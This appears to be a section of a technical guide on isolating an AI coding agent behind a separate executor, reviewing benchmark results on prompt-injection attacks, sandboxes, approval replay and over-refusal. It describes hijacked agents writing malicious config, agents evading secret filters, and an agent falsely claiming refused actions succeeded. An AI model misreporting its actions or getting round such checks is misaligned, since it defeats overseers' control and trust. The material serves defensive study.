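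Many files have this kind of delayed effect. NVIDIA lists shell start-up files, agent instructions such as `CLAUDE.md`, hooks that run a command on some event, and settings that start MCP servers. One agent can also compromise another this way. Fokou cites a case in which a hijacked GitHub Copilot wrote malicious instructions into Claude Code's configuration.

NVIDIA advises never letting an agent change an agent configuration file, even with the user's approval. A person who wants a change has to make it by hand. Tracekit Box does permit changes to the sensitive files on its own list if the user adds an explicit option. That list includes automated build jobs, editor tasks, Git settings and Tracekit Box's own configuration.

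The stricter rule suits files that control an agent or start programs on Ines's machine, since a test repair has no reason to touch them. The softer rule suits build jobs, which developers do sometimes want an assistant to fix. The shop's policy could combine the two:

```text
forbid edit_file   when path is under .git/ or .vscode/
forbid edit_file   when path is CLAUDE.md or .envrc
ask    edit_file   when path is under .github/workflows/
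```

These rules don't cover files that arrive from elsewhere. A stranger's repository may already contain harmful settings, so a program should read them only after the user consents, as Claude Code now does. Anthropic recommends treating the opening of a project, the loading of its settings and any connection to a local port like a request from the internet. Consent should cover only the settings the user accepted. The program can store a hash of those settings and ask again when a later commit changes them.

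An agent's stored memory needs the same caution, because an instruction planted there remains after the session ends. The shop can prevent this by starting every test repair with an empty memory.

No list of protected files is complete, because the source code the assistant writes can also be executed later. If Ines checks out `fix-tests` and runs the tests under her own account, the assistant's code runs with her permissions. She should run the branch in a sandbox until someone has reviewed it.

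### Floods of requests

A compromised agent can send valid requests until the executor runs out of memory, disk space or time. Fokou leaves this problem to quotas. They should apply to each session separately, so that Ines's assistant can't stop Tom's. For the shop, reasonable starting values might be:

| Resource | Limit for one session | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10 per second | The executor reads the next one later |
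| Open questions to Ines | 1 | The executor refuses further ones |
| A test run | 10 minutes, 2 GB of memory, 200 processes | The launcher ends the whole run |
| Temporary files | 5 GB | The worker can't write any more |

Tests may start other processes, so ending only the first process of a test run isn't enough. The Linux feature *cgroups* can limit and end a whole group of processes together. Sandlock instead counts processes and memory by intercepting system calls. Wang and Zheng consider this adequate for faulty code but recommend cgroups against deliberate attacks.

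The records of refusals need a limit too. For each job, Tracekit Box records up to 20 of its own connection refusals per second and only counts the rest. It permits 16 pending approvals at a time and 30 new ones per minute, which still seems far too many for one person to read.

A flood of requests can also weaken a safety check. By default, OpenParallax allows its reviewing model 100 calls a day, and once those are used up it relies on its fixed rules and classifier alone. Fokou argues that these are sufficient. Refusing any request that needed the model's review would be safer, although an attacker could then use up the calls to block legitimate work.

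Ines also needs a way to stop a session without the agent blocking it, such as a command on her separate approval socket. When a job stops in Tracekit Box, the proxy closes all network connections first, so the agent can't send data out in the last few seconds.

### Harm from a series of permitted requests

The shop's policy doesn't limit the number of edits, so a compromised assistant could delete the whole project a few lines at a time, and each request would pass. The executor can prevent this by limiting the total changes per session, for instance to 500 deleted lines and 20 changed files. An attacker could still spread the damage over several sessions, so each project should also have a daily limit. These limits will sometimes interrupt legitimate work such as a large clean-up, which Ines can approve separately.

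Budgets limit damage, while reversible operations let someone repair it. Several systems offer a form of this:

- OpenParallax saves a copy of a file before overwriting or deleting it. By default it keeps 100 copies, for up to 30 days. If new copies push out old ones, an agent could get rid of a good copy by making 100 trivial changes, so the executor should keep the first copy from each session regardless.
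- Sandlock can collect a command's file changes separately, and the user then accepts or discards them together.
- Tracekit Box returns all of a job's changes as one patch. It decides on every file before it writes any of them to the real project.
- Claude Cowork can give an agent a folder in which it may write but not delete. Permission to write can still be enough to destroy a file's contents.

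Collecting changes for a single review suits the shop well because Ines sees their total effect, but it can't undo anything that has left the machine. Somebody may have fetched a pushed commit before Ines removes it, and nobody can recall an email. Wang and Zheng suggest holding back outgoing web requests until the user accepts the result. Sandlock doesn't do this yet, and delaying requests wouldn't work for a program that needs the reply to continue. Actions that affect anything outside the machine therefore need stricter checks beforehand.

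Restoring an earlier state can create a security problem. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) assumes that an attacker may send old authorization tokens and repeat earlier requests after a restore. The trusted side therefore uses its own records to determine which calls are still valid. If Ines returns the project to its state at 14:00, the executor must not restore its own database too, or an approval she gave once could authorize a second run. It must also delete the record that the tests passed at 14:05, because the restored files are not the ones that were tested.

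## How much does the separation help when it is measured, and what does it cost?

An executor can err by carrying out a harmful request or by refusing a legitimate one. A useful test has to count both errors, because an executor that refused everything would stop every attack. Two independent researchers have published such counts for systems close to the shop's design: Jing in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* and Fokou for OpenParallax.

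### The separation-of-duties benchmark

Jing's system has four roles. A planner drafts each action, a policy gate decides on it, a privileged program carries it out, and an auditor later reviews the log. The gate and the privileged program together do the job of the shop's executor. Jing wrote 313 test cases before evaluating any version of the system:

| Group | Cases | What the cases contain |
|---|---|---|
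| Normal work | 54 | File operations in the workspace, read-only queries |
| Openly dangerous actions | 74 | Deleting protected files, changing privileges |
| Disguised attacks | 122 | Dangerous actions in forms that a text rule may miss |
| Attacks on approvals | 31 | Changing a file after approval, reusing an approval |
| Faults | 32 | A missing policy, an unwritable log |

Five of the disguised attacks could never have run, because the shell doesn't recognize the command. Jing excludes them so that they aren't counted as attacks the gate stopped, and counts successes among the other 117.

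Jing compared eight variants of the system. The table leaves out two intermediate ones:

| Variant | Disguised attacks that succeeded | 95% interval | Normal tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 94.0–99.5% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the command's text | 43.6% | 35.0–52.6% | 0% |
| Typed operations only | 22.2% | 9.0–45.2% | 0% |
| Full policy layer | 30.8% | 23.1–39.6% | 0% |
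| Full policy layer with a check of the approved file's bytes | 30.8% | 23.1–39.6% | 0% |
| The same with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 4.1–14.0% | 11.1% |

The result for typed operations rests on only 18 cases, because that variant can't accept a command string. Its interval is wide enough to overlap those of the text gate and the full policy layer, so the benchmark doesn't establish how much typed operations help.

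The sandbox's contribution is clearer, since it stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that got past the policy layer. Many of these attacks used a link, Python's file functions or an unusual spelling of a path. A rule that checks text can miss these, but the sandbox acts on the file access itself.

Even the last variant permitted 17 of the 74 openly dangerous actions (23.0%). Jing counts a decision to ask a person as permission, on the assumption that an agent working alone might grant its own request. Jing also defines a stricter count, in which only automatic permission counts as execution, but gives no main results for it. It is therefore unclear how many of the 17 actions would have been referred to a person.

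Jing also tested two protections for approvals. Checking an approved file's bytes again just before it ran raised the share of changes blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. Making each approval valid only once raised the share of replays blocked from 77.8% to 100%. In a separate test that executed the actions, two of seven altered requests deleted a decoy file before the byte check was added, and none did afterwards.

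### Did the real sandbox behave as predicted?

The 7.7% comes partly from simulation. Jing wrote a model of what the sandbox would refuse and applied it to the cases without running them all. Jing then ran 94 of the disguised attacks against the real sandbox, using a copy of the system. Of these runs, 66 gave a usable result, and in 5 of them (7.6%) the attack had an effect.

The two percentages are almost equal, but only by coincidence. The simulation had predicted 3.0% for the same 66 attacks. Across all 94, it had predicted that five would succeed, but none of the five attacks that succeeded was one it had predicted.

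Three of the five successful attacks deleted files inside the workspace. A fourth result was unreliable because the agent had created its own scratch files. The fifth attack deleted a file outside the workspace, on another disk volume, without any error message. Jing's simulation assumed that a sandbox that blocks writing to a file also blocks deleting it, but this sandbox didn't block deletion on other volumes.

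The best evidence for the sandbox comes from running the same attacks with and without it. In 88 valid pairs, 45 attacks ran only when the sandbox was off, and none ran only when it was on. In the first attempt without the sandbox, two attacks reached the live system and deleted a protected file, which Jing had to restore, so anyone who repeats the test should use a machine that holds nothing else.

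### Instructions in the prompt as the only safeguard

For comparison, Jing told three models to require explicit approval for any dangerous action and asked each to judge 150 of the cases five times. The most common decision counted:

| Model | Disguised attacks permitted | Normal tasks not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53 of 59 (89.8%) | 1 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56 of 59 (94.9%) | 0 of 30 |
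| GPT-6 Astra | 59 of 59 (100%) | 0 of 30 |

These figures also count a request for confirmation as execution. GPT-6 Astra never refused outright, but it asked for confirmation in 32.7% of all its calls. On normal tasks, DeepSeek's model asked in 62.7% of calls and Claude in 28.0%. Jing's rule is reasonable for an agent that nobody supervises, but with an attentive person answering, the models would probably have permitted fewer attacks than the table suggests, and they would have interrupted much more harmless work.

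The models were also inconsistent, whereas a fixed rule gives the same answer every time. Depending on the model, five runs of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, even at the setting meant to minimize random variation. The comparison with Jing's system is approximate because the models judged a smaller sample of the cases.

### Parallax and the fully compromised agent

Fokou first sent attacks to an agent with a working model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B refused to propose any of the harmful actions, whether or not OpenParallax's checks were on, so the test couldn't measure the checks' effect. In a brief manual trial, the much smaller Qwen 2.5 3B did propose harmful actions.

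Fokou therefore took the model out of the test. In this *Assume-Compromise Evaluation*, a test program sends harmful tool calls directly to the engine's checks, as a fully compromised agent could. The method suits an executor well because the result doesn't depend on how well models resist attacks today.

The engine checks an action in up to four tiers: fixed rules, a set of text patterns together with a classifier, a separate language model, and a person. Fokou sent it 280 attacks and 50 legitimate actions under two settings:

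| Setting | Attacks blocked | Legitimate actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 277 of 280 (98.9%) | 0 of 50 |
| Strictest | 280 of 280 (100%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |

In the default setting, the classifier skips seven kinds of action, including writing files and sending email, and the language model reviews them instead. In the strictest setting, the classifier reviews every action, and it caused 14 of the 18 wrong refusals, each time with complete confidence. Fokou had trained it to recognize prompt injections in text, not harmful actions.

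The reviewing model caused the other four. Fokou attributes them to variation between runs, since the two settings treat those commands identically. The default setting could therefore have refused some of them in another run, so its score of zero is partly luck. The sample is also small. As a rule of thumb, a system that refuses none of *n* legitimate tasks could still have a true refusal rate as high as about 3/*n*, which is 6% for 50 tasks.

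The default setting let through the deletion of a temporary file, a web request to a plausible-looking address, and a command that prints the environment variables. Fokou calls these cases ambiguous, but the last could still be serious on a machine that keeps API keys in those variables.

Fokou also gives the number of attacks that each tier stopped:

| Tier | Attacks stopped | Median time for a decision |
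|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 43 | Under 1 ms |
| Text patterns and classifier | 163 | 1.9 s |
| Reviewing model | 73 | 2.1 s |
| Person | 1 | Not measured |

The counts add up to 280, so they can only describe the strictest setting. They don't support Fokou's claim that the first two tiers would be enough on their own, because the reviewing model stopped about a quarter of the attacks.

Fokou tested the last tier with 12 more ambiguous actions and simulated the person's answers. Only four actions reached the simulated person. The earlier tiers caught the other eight, which Fokou calls correct behaviour, but at least three of those eight must have been legitimate, because only five of the 12 actions were malicious.

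### How much legitimate work is refused?

In Jing's simulation, the sandbox initially refused 11 of the 54 normal tasks (20.4%). Five of these refusals were errors in the simulation, which had treated reading a file as writing to it. The other six (11.1%) were genuine, and all occurred because the policy allowed work in the temporary folder but the sandbox allowed writing only in the session's own directory. The gate itself refused no normal task. An administrator could avoid most of the genuine refusals by generating the policy's paths and the sandbox's paths from one list.

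Results for other systems vary widely. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites formal monitors that caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that agents completed fewer tasks when its policies were enforced, because the policies also blocked some legitimate steps. These results aren't closely comparable, since each depends on which tasks the researchers chose.

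An agent can also falsely report that a refused action succeeded. Singh and Srinivasa, whose experiments appear below, had an agent try to publish a status message. After each of four refusals, the agent claimed that it had published the message. In the shop, Ines should therefore rely on the executor's record of what happened.

### How much time do the checks take?

Applying fixed rules adds negligible delay compared with a call to the agent's model. *AgentWall* (2026) reports an average of 0.198 ms per decision over a handful of tests, and *AgentTrust* (2026) reports medians between 0.2 and 0.4 ms.

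Checks that use a classifier or a model are much slower. Fokou blames the classifier's 1.9 seconds on the way OpenParallax loads it and expects a better implementation to take less than 50 ms. The reviewing model's delay is harder to avoid. Reviewing each of 50 edits would add well over a minute and a half to the task. A busy coding assistant could also use up the model's daily call limit on legitimate work, unless a fixed rule settles most edits first.

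In Jing's system, the delay grew with the log, because the gate has to look up earlier approvals and originally read the whole file each time. A decision took 4 to 6 ms with an empty log. At 50,000 entries, finding the newest record took 164 ms and finding the oldest took 676 ms. Jing estimates that a system making a few hundred decisions a day would reach this size in a month or two. Reading the file backwards cut the time to 0.83 ms for the newest record and 228 ms for the oldest. A compromised agent could still slow the system down by repeatedly referring to very old approvals. The shop's executor keeps approvals in a database table, where an index would avoid the search.

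Some of the slowdown Jing measured came from the test program, which also read the whole log. In day-long runs, the delay grew by 50 ms for every 10,000 entries before the fix and by 25 ms after it. With a corrected test program, it grew by 4.6 ms.

The lock that stopped Jing's system from losing log records also made each write slower. The main benchmark ran one action at a time and left no gaps in the log, so it would not have revealed those losses.

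### What the two results can't establish

Both researchers tested their own systems on cases they had written, and both improved their systems during testing. Fokou's early runs showed that the policy didn't protect credential files, some system files or the agent's own folder. He added rules for these and 17 text patterns, then reported results for the refined policy. Jing froze the cases in advance, but the main results are for the fourth version of the system and the seventh revision of its policy. *AgentTrust*'s score of 96.7% on 630 independently written scenarios also came after its developers had patched the rules. A system's score on cases that exposed its earlier faults is weak evidence of how it handles new cases.

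Neither test used an attacker who studied the defence and adapted to it. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues that bypassed 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had reported attack success rates near zero. Most of those defences relied on prompts or detectors, so the warning applies more to OpenParallax's classifier and reviewing model than to a fixed rule about file paths.

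More importantly, neither experiment isolates the effect of having two processes. Fokou's test program sends well-formed tool calls to the engine's checks, so it measures how well those checks evaluate actions. It doesn't test whether an attacker could break out of the agent's sandbox, crash the engine with a malformed message or impersonate the agent on the connection. Jing assumes the agent can't change the gate, the policy or the log. Both systems might have scored the same with their rules inside the agent process, because none of the attacks tried to tamper with them. The best evidence for the process boundary itself still comes from the OpenSSH flaws that Provos and colleagues examined.

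### Newer tests

Nobody appears to have replicated either result, but three newer studies avoid some of these weaknesses.

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, used public benchmarks instead of their own attacks. Sapien has a model write a policy from the user's request before the agent reads any outside content. The policy can depend on earlier steps, for example by allowing a refund only to someone who appears in the transaction history. Tiffany and colleagues test security by checking whether a policy would permit any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. This is stricter than trying one prepared attack, because a fully hijacked agent could choose any sequence.

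Sapien's policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62–85% on Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks, where lists of permitted tools ruled out only about half as many. The agents completed at most a few percent fewer tasks than they did without restrictions. The lower range on Toolathlon suggests that policies would work less well in everyday use than results from short tasks indicate. The analysis assumes that the agent can't bypass the policy engine, so it too does not test the process boundary.

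Aljumaily and colleagues compared several defences on the same 13 tasks, with two small open-weight models as the agent. A separate program decided whether an attack had succeeded, without consulting any of the defences. Each figure for attacks comes from 156 runs and each figure for harmless tasks from 78:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, 1.5B model | Attacks that succeeded, 7B model | Harmless tasks completed, 1.5B model | Harmless tasks completed, 7B model |
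|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% | 50% | 99% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 65% | 55% | 59% | 100% |
| Marking of outside text, plus a detector | 10% | 0% | 37% | 100% |
| List of permitted tools | 42% | 67% | 78% | 99% |
| Simple checks on arguments | 10% | 21% | 73% | 100% |
| Careful checks on arguments | 9% | 22% | 68% | 95% |
| Permissions tied to the task | 1% | 8% | 71% | 99% |

Permissions tied to the task did not reduce the number of tasks the larger model completed. The smaller model completed more tasks with them, because they blocked its own mistakes. All the attacks that still succeeded were on one task, in which the agent was allowed to write a report and the attacker had it write a false one.

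With the larger model, the detector did better than any set of rules. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and nobody tried to write one that the detector would miss.

Aljumaily and colleagues wrote 33 variants of the attacks, with the same harmful arguments in different forms. The simple argument checks would have admitted 18 of them and the careful checks 6, although the two look equally good in the table. A fixed set of attacks can therefore fail to reveal the difference between a well-built executor and a carelessly built one.

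They also simulated a fully compromised model that tries everything it can. It defeated every defence based on prompts or detectors. Against permissions tied to the task, it still did something unauthorized in 23% of runs, but never anything in the most severe categories, such as running a shell command or changing a machine's settings. This protection depends on a complete policy. When each rule had a 20% chance of being left out, average harm rose from 0.69 to 1.62 on a ten-point scale.

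### When the executor delivers the secret

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested an arrangement much like the shop's. A coding agent works in a sandbox without network access, a guard checks its proposed calls, and a program outside the sandbox delivers the approved requests. They judged the outcome by what the receiving servers actually got and by comparing files before and after each run, so an error in a defence's own log couldn't distort the result. Their two main experiments used 110 and 300 runs:

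| Configuration | Runs with harm, first experiment | Runs with harm, second experiment | Harmless tasks completed, first | Harmless tasks completed, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7 of 14 | 12 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard only | 2 of 14 | 6 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox only | 0 of 14 | 0 of 36 | 6 of 8 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and outside program | 2 of 14 | 4 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |
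| The same, with a check for secrets | 0 of 14 | 2 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox alone prevented all the observed harm, but it also stopped every legitimate upload. Adding the outside program restored the uploads but also let secrets out again, because the rule checked only a request's destination, not its contents. The last configuration refused any message that contained a complete line from the secrets file. In the second experiment, the agent got past this check by sending a secret's value without its variable name.

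In a small follow-up, Singh and Srinivasa permitted only a few exact messages. This stopped both attacks, but it also blocked both legitimate uploads because the model had written a line break in a different form. Accepting harmless variations in format restored the uploads and still stopped the attacks. Each result comes from two repetitions with one model, so the percentages mean little, but the mechanism is clear. For the shop, an operation such as "send a report" would need rules about what the report may contain as well as where it may be sent.

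### What an independent test would need

Fokou and Jing have both released their test cases, so other researchers could repeat their experiments. An independent test should go further than repetition:

- Somebody other than the developers should write the cases and keep some hidden until the developers have frozen the rules. The attackers should know how the executor works and have time to adapt.
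- The test should measure effects on files and in delivered messages. Even this can miss harm. In one of Singh and Srinivasa's experiments, the scoring program found five messages with an encoded secret, and later decoding found three more.
- Errors need their own category. In another of their experiments, a reviewing model failed to give a usable answer in 12 of 18 calls, apparently because it ran out of room for its output. The system blocked all 12, which would have looked like success if they had counted blocked calls.
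- The legitimate tasks should come from real use, and there should be several hundred of them. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 tasks without a wrong refusal would put the refusal rate below about 1%.
- Real people should answer the requests for approval, with enough harmless requests among them to make the work tedious.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that tests should continue across restarts and restored backups, since harmful instructions can survive in stored data. It also distinguishes attacks the model refuses from attacks an outside program blocks, because only the outside block still holds when the model is compromised.

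A researcher could measure the effect of the separation itself by running the shop's policy in three setups: inside the agent process, in a second process under the same account, and in a second process under its own account. In each setup, the attacker could run code in the agent process. All three should answer ordinary requests the same way, so any difference in harm would come from the attacker changing or bypassing the rules. The same runs would show how much time the second process adds.
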